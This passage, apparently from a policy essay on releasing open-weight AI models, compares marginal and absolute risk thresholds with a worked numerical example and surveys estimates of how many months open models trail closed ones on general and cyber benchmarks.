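Any team doing this would have to protect the modified weights, since it would be trying to create a dangerous model. A safer study could use several older open models and harmless tasks, such as programming. Researchers would fine-tune each model using only methods published by its release date, then repeat this with methods available one and two years later. The results would show how quickly fine-tuning gains usually grow, though they might not carry over to biology.

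### A series of small steps

Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on marginal risk alone, because open models as a group can become dangerous even if each model stays within its safety margin.

Suppose the threshold is a worst-case score of 54, the best open model scores 41, and each new release adds 3 points. The next five releases score 44, 47, 50, 53 and 56. A rule that allows any release within 4 points of the current best would allow all five, including the last, which crosses the threshold. An absolute rule with an 8-point margin would allow the model at 44, because 44 plus 8 is 52, but block the one at 47, because 47 plus 8 is 55.

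Under the absolute rule, if one developer withholds its model and another publishes a similar one the next month, the first has given up the benefits of release and prevented very little harm. This is a fair argument for considering marginal risk, but every developer in the series can make it. A partial remedy is to fix the baseline for a time, for example by measuring each release against the best open model from a year earlier. The model at 47 in the example would then count as 6 points above the baseline instead of 3.

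In practice, the comparison changes quickly. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, measured on an index that combines many benchmarks. That figure counts an open model as having caught up once the closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the average lag is six months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, which advocates open models, found a similar lag of 4.4 months based on the length of task that models can complete.

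In cybersecurity, AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses Epoch AI's cyber index and gives a similar figure for GLM-5.3. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, the American centre placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind across several fields and thought the gap was widening. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put two open models 93 and 177 days behind in December.

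These estimates disagree about whether open models are catching up, but all of them are well under a year. Epoch AI thinks its figure may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models. AISI's figure could be too high for a determined attacker, since AISI made no special effort to improve the open models it tested.

The gpt-oss study shows how quickly a comparison can go out of date. It relied on gpt-oss scoring no higher overall than o3. Less than six months after the release, another open model, Kimi K2.5, scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index, slightly above o3's 147.3. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and a general index is a poor substitute for biology tests. Qwen3 Thinking, for instance, ranks above gpt-oss on the index but did worse on both of OpenAI's protocol-debugging tests. Still, a developer comparing a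 new release with the best open models in January 2026 faced a higher baseline than OpenAI had in August.

Open models also improved quickly on AISI's simulated network attack. AISI found that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, completed an average of 11 of the 32 steps. In July, Kimi K3 averaged 17 and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, according to UK AISI and CAISI. Kimi K3's average was well below the 28.5 of the best closed models, but it was a large advance on earlier downloadable models.

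An older model can still be useful to some attackers after a stronger one is released. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla's recommended set-up uses at least 64 AI chips. An attacker with one graphics processor may still prefer gpt-oss, so gpt-oss's safety margin has to last after a larger open model overtakes it.

The closed models that open ones are approaching have also become harder to declare safe. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. By June, GLM-5.2 had matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow cyber tasks. AISI cautions that its results don't show how models compare in other fields, but if open models are only a few months behind in biology too, their developers will soon face the same uncertainty about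 models they can't withdraw.
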